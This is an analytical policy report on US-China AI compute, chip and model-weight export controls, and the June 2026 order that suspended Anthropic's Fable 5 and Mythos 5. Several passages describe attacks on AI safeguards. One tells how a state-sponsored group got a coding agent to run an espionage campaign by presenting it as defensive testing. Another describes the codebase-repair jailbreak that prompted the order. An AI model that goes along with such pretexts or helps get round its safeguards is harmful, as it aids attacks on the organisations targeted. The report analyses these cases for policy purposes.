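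The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Huawei's main chip factory, SMIC, appears to have enough capacity for the processors themselves. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that making the chips it forecast for Huawei would take at most 20,000 silicon wafers a month, out of at least 45,000 that SMIC could process by the end of 2025. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls on them took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026.

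Huawei has adapted by using whatever memory it can get. Epoch AI estimates that half of the 1.5 million chips use a slower kind of memory that Chinese firms can supply, 430,000 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and 80,000 use further smuggled supplies. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 measured by computing speed, but would reach 3.2% measured by memory bandwidth.

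Controls on chipmaking equipment also limit Huawei. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC cannot match the circuit density of Nvidia's chips, which Epoch AI expects to stay twice as dense through 2030. Even in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12% to 18% of what Nvidia makes in 2028.

Such forecasts can change quickly. In January 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, forecast that China's total output for the year would equal 390,000 H200s. Its report, *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), averaged two very different forecasts, one of which assumed Huawei would take all the memory China could get. Epoch AI's September figure for Huawei alone is more than twice as high, partly because half of Huawei's chips turned out not to need HBM.

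**What Chinese developers say and do.** Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. CNAS reports that Chinese AI companies describe the chip shortage as their main bottleneck. Such statements can be self-serving, since a company may want more chips or an excuse for a late model. Claims of success with domestic chips, meanwhile, serve Beijing's campaign for self-reliance. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines one such claim from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, which says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators.

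Chinese companies' behavior suggests that Huawei's chips are not a good substitute for Nvidia's. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's chips and went back to Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI. Smuggled chips can also sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would not pay if Huawei's chips met their needs.

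### What 900,000 H200s could train

CNAS estimated that the 50% volume cap in the January 2026 rule would let China buy almost 900,000 H200-class chips. It started with Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips, and inferred from the H200's later launch that two million of them were H200s. Because the United States has about 85% of the compute outside China, CNAS assumed that American customers had bought the same share of the H200s, or 1.7 million. Half of that is 850,000, and AMD's MI325X adds about 40,000.

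Other analysts reached similar figures, partly from the same inputs. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimated a limit of up to one million chips (IFP 2026). Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) assumed that the two million H200s were American sales alone, which also gives a limit of one million. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* starts from a limit of 900,000 but projects that it will initially grow by 150,000 chips a quarter as American customers buy more.

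An H200 performs about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. Training runs typically achieve less than half the rated speed because chips wait for data and for one another, so suppose they achieve 40%. Over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, the total is

900,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This much compute would be over 600 times Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2. It would be enough for more than five training runs the size of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI speculatively puts at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

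No single Chinese developer would have had all of this compute. The chips would have been split among several companies and many data centres, and much of their time would have been used to serve customers. If ten companies had shared them equally and each had used its whole share for one run, each would have had 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about half the Grok 4 estimate, but far more than any Chinese model in Epoch AI's data is known to have used.

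The licences could therefore have removed much of the shortage. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia makes about 26 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026. If 900,000 H200s from Nvidia's total went to China, the remainder would be only about 12 times what China received. Far fewer chips actually reached China.

### How far behind are the models?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average difference was 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). These figures compare open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, but Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai make most of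 the leading open models.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a similar comparison for hacking skills in its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short security tasks. It also tested them on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On the long attack, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

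AISI warned that these results do not predict whether open models will match the much larger jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. A joint test with the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) soon gave some reason to doubt that they will. The institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that month, on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on 20 of the flaws on average. In the 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models did so six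 and seven times.

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so they were comparing the models' capabilities rather than what the public could get from them. They called the results preliminary because Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, with the newer GLM-5.3 leading the open models. Together these figures show no steady trend in the size of the gap.

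Estimates of the lag also depend on the tests used. CAISI's estimates are larger than Epoch AI's, and Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, attributes much of the difference to CAISI's choice of benchmarks, one of which is private. It also criticises both organisations for testing programming with a bare-bones setup instead of the tools that models train with. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on public and private tests and found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. But private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and poor hosting can lower the scores.

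Even doubling Epoch AI's figure gives a lag of about eight months. None of these measurements supports a policy that depends on American developers having a lead of several years.

### Why a small lag can accompany a large shortage

Epoch AI's data include training-compute estimates for some of the models. Those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
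|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 came out five months after Grok 4 and scored within a point of it, using less than a hundredth of the compute. It also scored 20 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute, because training methods had improved greatly since GPT-4. Later developers need less compute to reach the same level, so part of the effect of a compute shortage is a delay in reaching that level.

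Better methods alone probably do not explain the short delay. GPT-5 used about eleven times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, on these estimates. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given score to a third every year, Moonshot should have been more than two years behind, but it came close to GPT-5's score in less than six months. Some of the difference may come from errors in the estimates or from tuning to public tests, and some from what Chinese developers learn from American models through published research or distillation.

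The final training run also uses only part of a company's compute. OpenAI and xAI use large amounts for experiments and for serving customers, which the table doesn't include. And a benchmark tests one copy of a model, so a country that can run 10,000 copies gets the same score as one that can run a million.

Evidence on the number of copies is indirect. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. That is consistent with a shortage of chips for serving customers, but also with low prices and weak demand. Prices suggest that Chinese developers have found ways to use less computing per answer, which would let them serve many more users with the chips they have. AISI calculated that one attempt at its long attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

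### Smuggling, renting and distillation

Chinese developers also obtain computing, or the benefits of it, in ways that American chip licences have not stopped.

**Smuggled chips.** Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That would be roughly a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. The 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

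The researchers combined two estimates. For the first, they added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing or been diverted, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which raised the estimate to about 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave about 700,000.

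The estimate depends on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators and reporters find about a quarter of it, a figure influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nearly 90% of the alleged diversion comes from two cases. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware, but the indictment explicitly identifies only $510 million worth as having reached China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that appears to have fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. ChinaTalk's earlier estimate of 452,000 adds little independent support because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both borrowed from the same CNAS study.

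Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy around 180,000 H100-equivalents. This is only one route, so a total of several hundred thousand across all routes is plausible.

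**Rented computing.** Before the November 2026 rule, Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies offer about 9 million H100-equivalents for rent, out of roughly 20 million sold from 2022 to 2025. China's share is unknown. ChinaTalk's total of 2.7 million includes rented Western computing, while Epoch AI's figures imply that a little under two million were inside China at the end of 2025. The difference suggests that Chinese companies rent several hundred thousand, but the two totals use different methods and perhaps cover different dates. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

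Renting chips may matter more for training than its share of the total suggests, because a cloud company can offer thousands of linked chips in one building, while smugglers deliver servers in small lots.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, reduces the number of experiments a developer needs to run. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It argued that distillation undermines the chip controls by letting Chinese laboratories close a gap that the controls are meant to preserve, and that observers mistake the resulting progress for proof that the controls have failed.

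Sixteen million exchanges are too few to train a model from scratch. At 2,000 tokens each, they would come to 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. They could be plenty for the later stages of training, in which a model learns to reason and use tools. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that training much smaller models on about 800,000 examples from its R1 model had made them far better at reasoning. But nobody outside these companies knows how much they used the copied answers, or how much worse their models would be without them.

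The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weak results on exploits. American models normally refuse to write exploits, so a model trained on their answers would learn little about how to write them. But Moonshot may instead have spent less on training in this area.

If Chinese developers can use distillation to learn from American models for as long as companies sell access to them, chip controls produce a shorter lead than the difference in chips suggests. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, argues that distillation on a large scale still takes advanced chips. This is true, but it only partly defends the controls, because distillation takes far fewer chips than developing the same abilities independently.

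### The case against the controls

The best-known objection to chip controls is that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, in late 2024, used 2,048 H800 chips for about two months and cost $5.6 million. Many commentators concluded that advanced chips mattered less than US officials had thought. But the H800 was the full-speed chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 controls, so the run is better evidence of a flaw in those controls than of success without good chips. The $5.6 million also excludes earlier research and experiments.

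American developers can adopt efficient methods too, and gain more from them because they have more chips. That advantage helps them keep the best models, but it does little to prevent dangers that begin at a fixed level of ability, such as help with biological weapons, because efficiency lets a developer with few chips reach that level sooner.

A more serious objection is that the controls speed up the growth of China's chip industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to be used for training. Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's, but Epoch AI describes how that could change. Chinese labs that cannot get Nvidia chips use Huawei's instead, find the faults and help fix them, which makes the chips more useful to the next customer.

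Supporters reply that Beijing favours domestic chips whatever Washington does. IFP expects Beijing to keep up demand for them through purchasing rules, and argues that American chips would add to China's supply because Huawei cannot make enough to meet demand. Beijing restricted imports of the H200 after Washington had allowed them, which supports the claim that it favours domestic chips. But this also weakens the argument about supply, because Beijing is accepting less compute now in exchange for a stronger industry later.

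Some defenders of the controls overstate how hopeless Huawei's position is. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. But by Epoch AI's later figures, a hundredfold increase over 2026 would give Huawei nearly four times what Nvidia makes this year. Epoch AI still expects Huawei to remain far behind through 2030, mainly because of limits on memory and equipment. Those limits come from other export controls, which Washington could keep even if it allowed more chip sales to China.

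Nvidia argues that the sales it lost in China would have paid for research, and that programmers who learn on its chips keep the world's software tied to American hardware. Nvidia says in its annual report that it is "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Bernstein analysts thought its share of Chinese AI chip sales could fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8%.

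Nvidia's loss of revenue is small for now. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, said demand for its most advanced production was about three times its capacity, and CNAS doubts that Nvidia could serve China without delaying other customers. The loss would grow if the shortage ended. Nvidia's argument about influence is stronger, because it matches Epoch AI's account of how Huawei's software could improve. But Huawei cannot win many customers abroad while it has too few chips to meet demand in China, and large American sales to China would let Huawei export more of its chips.

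China can also retaliate. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths after the United States extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. Both governments suspended these measures the following month, so retaliation can force Washington to give up some restrictions. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruption in semiconductor supply, which gives Beijing a reason for restraint in a wider conflict over chips. That estimate does not cover minerals, where China has the advantage.

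### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed if Chinese companies had been free to buy American chips after 2022. The gap in compute between the two countries is large, but the controls did not cause all of it. Five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. They have far more money to spend on it than Chinese developers, who might have bought fewer chips even without the controls. But the Chinese developers' low revenue could itself be a result of the controls, since a company without chips has less to sell.

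Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei became the largest source of rated computing power in China after the American restriction on the H20 interrupted Nvidia's sales in 2025. Washington later allowed H20 purchases again, but Beijing discouraged them, so part of the shortage since then has been China's own choice. China might not have made that choice if the United States had never shown that it could cut off supplies.

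The H20 restriction is the closest thing to an experiment. Before it, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s in little more than a year, equal in computing speed to about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. During the roughly three months the restriction lasted, smugglers sold over $1 billion worth of other chips, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. These chips had about the same total computing speed as the H20s sold legally in an average three months, but there were less than a tenth as many of them, and their combined memory bandwidth was far lower. Smuggling could therefore replace the lost H20s much better for training models than for serving users. The comparison is rough because smugglers were already selling chips before the restriction began.

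The H200 licences might have provided a better test by showing what Chinese developers could do with several hundred thousand more good chips, but China's import restrictions prevented this.

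## Can trained models be export-controlled too?

Estimates of China's compute shortage are based on chip counts, but a Chinese laboratory could get around the shortage by obtaining the weights of a leading American model. A government that restricts chip exports therefore also has to consider who can obtain trained models.

Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,500 H100s running for 90 days, if they achieve 40% of their rated speed. Running the finished model takes far fewer chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each take up 2.8 terabytes and fit in the memory of three eight-chip H200 servers. A 10-gigabit connection, which is ordinary in a data centre, can transfer them in under 40 minutes.

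The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Trump administration later declined to enforce, contained the first American control on model weights. BIS explained that developers often publish the basic design and supporting code of their models, and that competitors can work out much of the rest more easily than they can train new weights. It judged that weights were at even greater risk of diversion than chips, because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly.

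Chip controls would still have some effect if a model were stolen. The thief would need chips to use it on a large scale, and the copy would become outdated, since the best models improve every few months.

### Four ways for a model to reach a rival

A rival can steal a model's weights, receive them from the developer, pay to use the model over a network, or download weights that the developer has made public. Export law treats these four cases very differently.

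**Theft.** Export licensing applies when a developer chooses to export a model, so it does not stop a foreign intelligence service from hacking the developer and stealing one. BIS can reduce this risk only indirectly, by attaching security conditions to the licences it grants. The January 2025 rule did this for data centres abroad. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025), they had to keep controlled weights on dedicated machines, vet their staff, and limit how fast each connection could send data out. If a connection was fast enough to leak the whole model within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, reviewed set of functions. For a 2.8-terabyte model, that speed is about 180 kilobytes per second, which is slower than most home broadband.

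**Transfer.** A developer may deliberately send weights to a customer, a subsidiary or a rented data centre in another country. This is the closest equivalent to shipping a chip, and export law fits it well because the sender knows what is leaving and where it is going, and BIS can require the sender to get a licence.

Most customers pay to use a model over the internet and never receive its weights. They send requests and receive answers, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. This access is enough for distillation or for an attack. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. The group got the model to cooperate by presenting the work as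 defensive security testing, and the AI carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

It is unclear how far export law covers paid access to models, for the same reason that its coverage of rented computing is unclear. In the 2025 rule, BIS wrote that it was imposing no new restrictions on APIs, and the conditions for approved data centres said that a ban would follow only if the US government placed equivalent limits on computers in the United States. Paid access helps security because the developer can monitor how people use the model and close their accounts. Someone who holds the weights can train away the safeguards without the developer knowing.

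Openly releasing a model's weights is the widest form of export, because every foreign government and company can get them. American export law exempts open release.

### The control on closed weights

The January 2025 rule created a new entry on the control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that a closed model fell under this entry if its training, including later fine-tuning, used at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS believed no existing model met this threshold but expected some soon would.

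An exporter needed a licence to send such weights to any country. BIS would normally refuse, except for the United States' 18 closest partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of those places could also keep weights in most other countries without a licence if the data centre met the security conditions. An American cloud company could therefore have served Brazilian customers from Brazil. BIS also applied the rule to weights that a foreign company trained abroad on controlled chips, in effect treating them as a product of the data centre.

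The 10²⁶ threshold tracked a model's capabilities only roughly. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates of training compute, the control would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5, which scored higher on Epoch AI's index. As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold will miss more of the highly capable models.

BIS also let the threshold rise with open models. A closed model was exempt if it was trained with less compute than the most heavily trained model with published weights. The idea is sensible, since there is little point in requiring a license to export a model inferior to one anyone can download. But BIS again used training compute to measure capability. If a Chinese company had published the weights of an inefficiently trained model that used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed American model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would have become exempt, even if it was much more capable.

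Developers who built closed models on top of published ones were also exempt if their additional training stayed below 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher.

None of this restricted a model. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), told BIS officials not to enforce it. ECCN 4E091 stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule on remote access removed it, together with the provision on weights trained abroad, as Holland & Knight notes. BIS kept narrower control over some weights through the conditions in its H200 licences.

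### Why publication ends control

The EAR do not apply to published technology or software, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Examples include a textbook on chip design and a program on a public website. ECCN 4E091 likewise excluded published weights, but according to Mondaq, the exclusion depended on the terms of the model's licence. A developer that let people download a model but forbade them to share it might not have published it in this sense.

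Because of the exclusion, a developer would have needed a licence under the 2025 rule to send its model weights to one bank in Brazil, but not to post them for everybody, including the Chinese army. The rule's conditions for data centres ended with an assurance that nothing in them would prevent the "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

BIS defended the exemption as a policy choice, writing that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish open models without a licence "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*). By including "currently", BIS left itself free to change its mind as models grew more dangerous.

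The First Amendment might limit the government's power to control the export of trained models. The amendment makes it very hard for the government to impose a prior restraint, which is a ban on speech before it is published. The case law on computer code is less settled than *The Open Weight Paradox* claims. The paper says that courts have consistently treated code as protected speech and would apply the strictest test to a ban on publishing it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which arose from export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not demand the strictest test. A year earlier, another appeals court had struck down the licensing of encryption source code as a prior restraint. It withdrew that decision so that the full court could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the full court could rule.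 In 2001, a third court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that code does things as well as expressing ideas, and that the government may regulate what it does.

These cases concerned programs that people write and read. It is harder to argue that weights are protected speech, because people don't write them and can't read ideas in a list of 2.8 trillion numbers. But researchers study open weights and exchange findings about them, and a ban on publishing weights would stop some of that discussion. A government that wanted to license open releases would have an argument, particularly if it could point to a specific danger such as help with biological weapons, but it could not be confident of winning.

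Openness and export control therefore conflict directly when the thing released is a model. They don't conflict over safety reports, although these are also publications and fall outside the EAR. Someone who downloads the weights has the model itself, while someone who reads the report learns which dangers the developer tested for, what the tests showed and which safeguards it chose, but would still need chips, data and staff to build a model. Their sizes give some idea of how much more the weights contain. The text of a 200-page report takes up less than a megabyte, and Kimi K3's weights take up about three million times as much. A developer can obey both a disclosure law and an export control by publishing the report and withholding the weights. Reports can still contain useful hints about training or weak safeguards, so developers must decide what to leave out.

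### The order of 12 June 2026

The United States was not enforcing its general control on model weights, but it restricted particular models by letter. In April 2026 Anthropic had given a small group of companies and agencies early access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, so that they could repair their own systems first. On 9 June Anthropic publicly launched Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, a related model with restricted access.

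Fable 5 was available for less than four days. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called someone in the administration on Thursday about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday.

It was an "is-informed" letter, the same kind of private notice that the government had used a year earlier to restrict Nvidia's H20. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it. Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model, or to give access to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

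The order applied to foreigners inside the country under the concept of a deemed export. If an engineer from India sees controlled technology in a California office, the EAR treat this as an export to India. BIS uses the concept for laboratories and chip designers, which can check the status of a few hundred employees. Anthropic said Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people. The company could not quickly tell which of them were foreign, so late on Friday it switched off both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Its older models stayed online.

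Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter contained no specific explanation and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood the jailbreak to consist of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. The statement also says that government and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once.

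Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak for the safeguards. It said that it relied on making jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and on monitoring users to catch the rest. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

The government eased the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a selected group of trusted American companies and agencies, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 30 June, eighteen days after the order, Lutnick lifted the restrictions on both models in a second letter. Fable 5 became available to the public worldwide again on 1 July, and Anthropic began arranging access to Mythos 5 for foreign partners.

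### What the order could and could not do

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* treats the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. BIS had written a control on models before, in ECCN 4E091, but had never taken a model away from its users. Commerce has no general power to make an American company withdraw a product from American customers. Here it banned access by foreigners, and because it was hard to separate them from American users, Anthropic suspended access for everyone within hours. Export law can therefore act as an emergency brake on a domestic release, although nobody designed it for that purpose.

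The order worked because the weights were on computers that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had posted them for download on Tuesday, a letter on Friday could not have recalled any copies. The order also restricted the use of two finished models but left Anthropic free to train the next one with its American staff. Chatham House similarly argues that restrictions at release do not slow the development of more capable models.

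The order's legal basis was uncertain. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip policy in the State Department and the White House, told ChinaTalk that there were probably ways to regulate API access under export law, but that it was hard to understand the legal reasoning without reading the letter. BIS had long advised that a company selling computing power is not exporting anything, and a customer who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the model's weights. The order's scope is also unclear to outsiders. Anthropic wrote that it covered foreign nationals, while Mayer Brown wrote of foreign persons, a term that normally excludes permanent residents in export law.

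Anthropic could have challenged the order, but only on limited grounds. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the general statute on public comment and court review of agency decisions. A company can still argue in court that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but such a case takes longer than eighteen days.

There was still a real security case for acting. Anthropic had reported that a preview of Mythos found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. The 2025 espionage campaign had shown that attackers can do harm with paid access alone, and that they can get it by pretending to be defenders. The jailbreak Anthropic described, a request to find and repair flaws, looks much the same whether the user owns the code or plans to attack it. No statute allowed an official who heard about it on a Thursday to order a quick, reasoned suspension,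 since the executive order of 2 June had only set up voluntary testing. Waiting for certainty might have given attackers weeks with the model.

McGuire supported the broader change of policy. He thought the administration was right that very capable models need regulation, and he valued export controls as a way to limit a technology to people a government trusts. But he objected to regulating reactively and without a framework that let companies know what to expect.

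The evidence that this jailbreak was dangerous is weak, but almost all of it comes from Anthropic. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter, but the government has given no comparable public account of its reasons. The quick reversal is consistent with Anthropic's claim that the matter was a misunderstanding, but also with the government having used the time to satisfy itself about the safeguards.

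Secrecy also made the motive hard to judge. Earlier in the year the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before given to an American company, and the two were in court, so a reader might suspect a vendetta. However, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners that same month, reportedly at the government's request, which suggests a wider concern about cyber capabilities. With public criteria, outsiders could have judged which motive was more likely, and other developers would have known what level of risk leads to a recall.

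Nationality was also a poor guide to who was dangerous. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal, and a Chinese agent can open an account under an American name. The order excluded many people who were no threat and some who were helping, including Britain's AISI, which had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The export control obstructed the kind of safety testing that developers report under disclosure laws, because it shut out foreign testers and the developer's own foreign researchers.

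### How allies reacted

Allied governments learned that their access depended on a letter they could not read. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the order withdrew it days later. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technological sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) quotes her and compares the cutoff to Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks, which exposed American surveillance of foreign internet traffic. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary at the time of the leaks, expects the same commercial result, a search for alternatives to American suppliers. Some 46 countries were already putting public money into 135 national AI projects.

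Kerry mainly objects that the order contradicted the administration's own plan to sell American AI to the world. The plan depends on foreign customers building on American models, and they have less reason to do so if Washington can switch the models off overnight. He wants Congress to pass a law that sets up a regular review of the most capable models and basic transparency rules.

In mid-June, McGuire pointed to another contradiction. He said the order kept Canadians from using American models, while loopholes let the chips used to make such models go to China. That was a fair description of the priorities at the time, but the contrast is weaker now because BIS tightened its chip rules in November.

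Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, look at the problem from the position of a country without its own frontier developer. If defenders come to rely on the best models to find flaws in hospitals and power grids, losing access to those models becomes a security risk. They note that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. Few countries can afford to train a competing model, so they recommend combining negotiated guarantees, domestic computing to run models, and open-weight models as a reserve.

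An open-weight model is attractive as a backup because no government can take back a copy already on a user's servers. The leading open models are mostly Chinese. Five weeks after the June order, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights before the end of July. Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than the best American models, so it was not a full substitute for attackers or defenders. But each sudden cutoff gives companies in allied countries another reason to accept a somewhat weaker model that they can keep.

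For a country that also wants to lead in AI, this is the main drawback of controlling access to models. It may be worth accepting for a short time when a new model has a dangerous ability that others lack. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber skills, so such a restriction can keep an ability scarce for roughly that long at most.

### China's draft controls

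China may now restrict exports of its own models. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. ChinaTalk (2026) found that most of the proposed entries concern AI. Earlier additions mainly protected China's dominance in fields such as rare-earth processing and battery materials.

The draft would require a licence to export the weights of a large model, and also unpublished source code, design details and methods for training the model or running it faster. It covers a model that meets any one of three tests:

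- at least 10²⁶ operations of training compute;
- at least two trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights;
- "global leading" capability, which means a place in the world's top ten on public evaluations.

The first test repeats the threshold in ECCN 4E091. By Epoch AI's estimates, no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached it, and the largest training run had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The second test, based on parameter count, already applies to four models, including Kimi K3. Chinese developers short of compute often build very large models that use only a small share of their parameters for each answer, so parameter count identifies their best models better than training compute does. A developer could still stay under the threshold by making its next model slightly smaller. The third test is the broadest. The top ten can be for overall performance,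 safety, training efficiency or the number of user requests, and the draft does not say whose rankings count. This test avoids the weakness of a pure compute threshold, but it leaves companies to guess whether they are covered.

The ministries exempted technology that is already public, through open weights or published papers. The American rule had protected publication itself, including future releases. Because the Chinese exemption covers only what is already public, a company might need a licence before posting a new leading model. ChinaTalk notes that the draft does not settle what counts as exporting a model. A form for exporters includes a question about technology they send abroad without a contract, which suggests that the ministries have open releases in mind.

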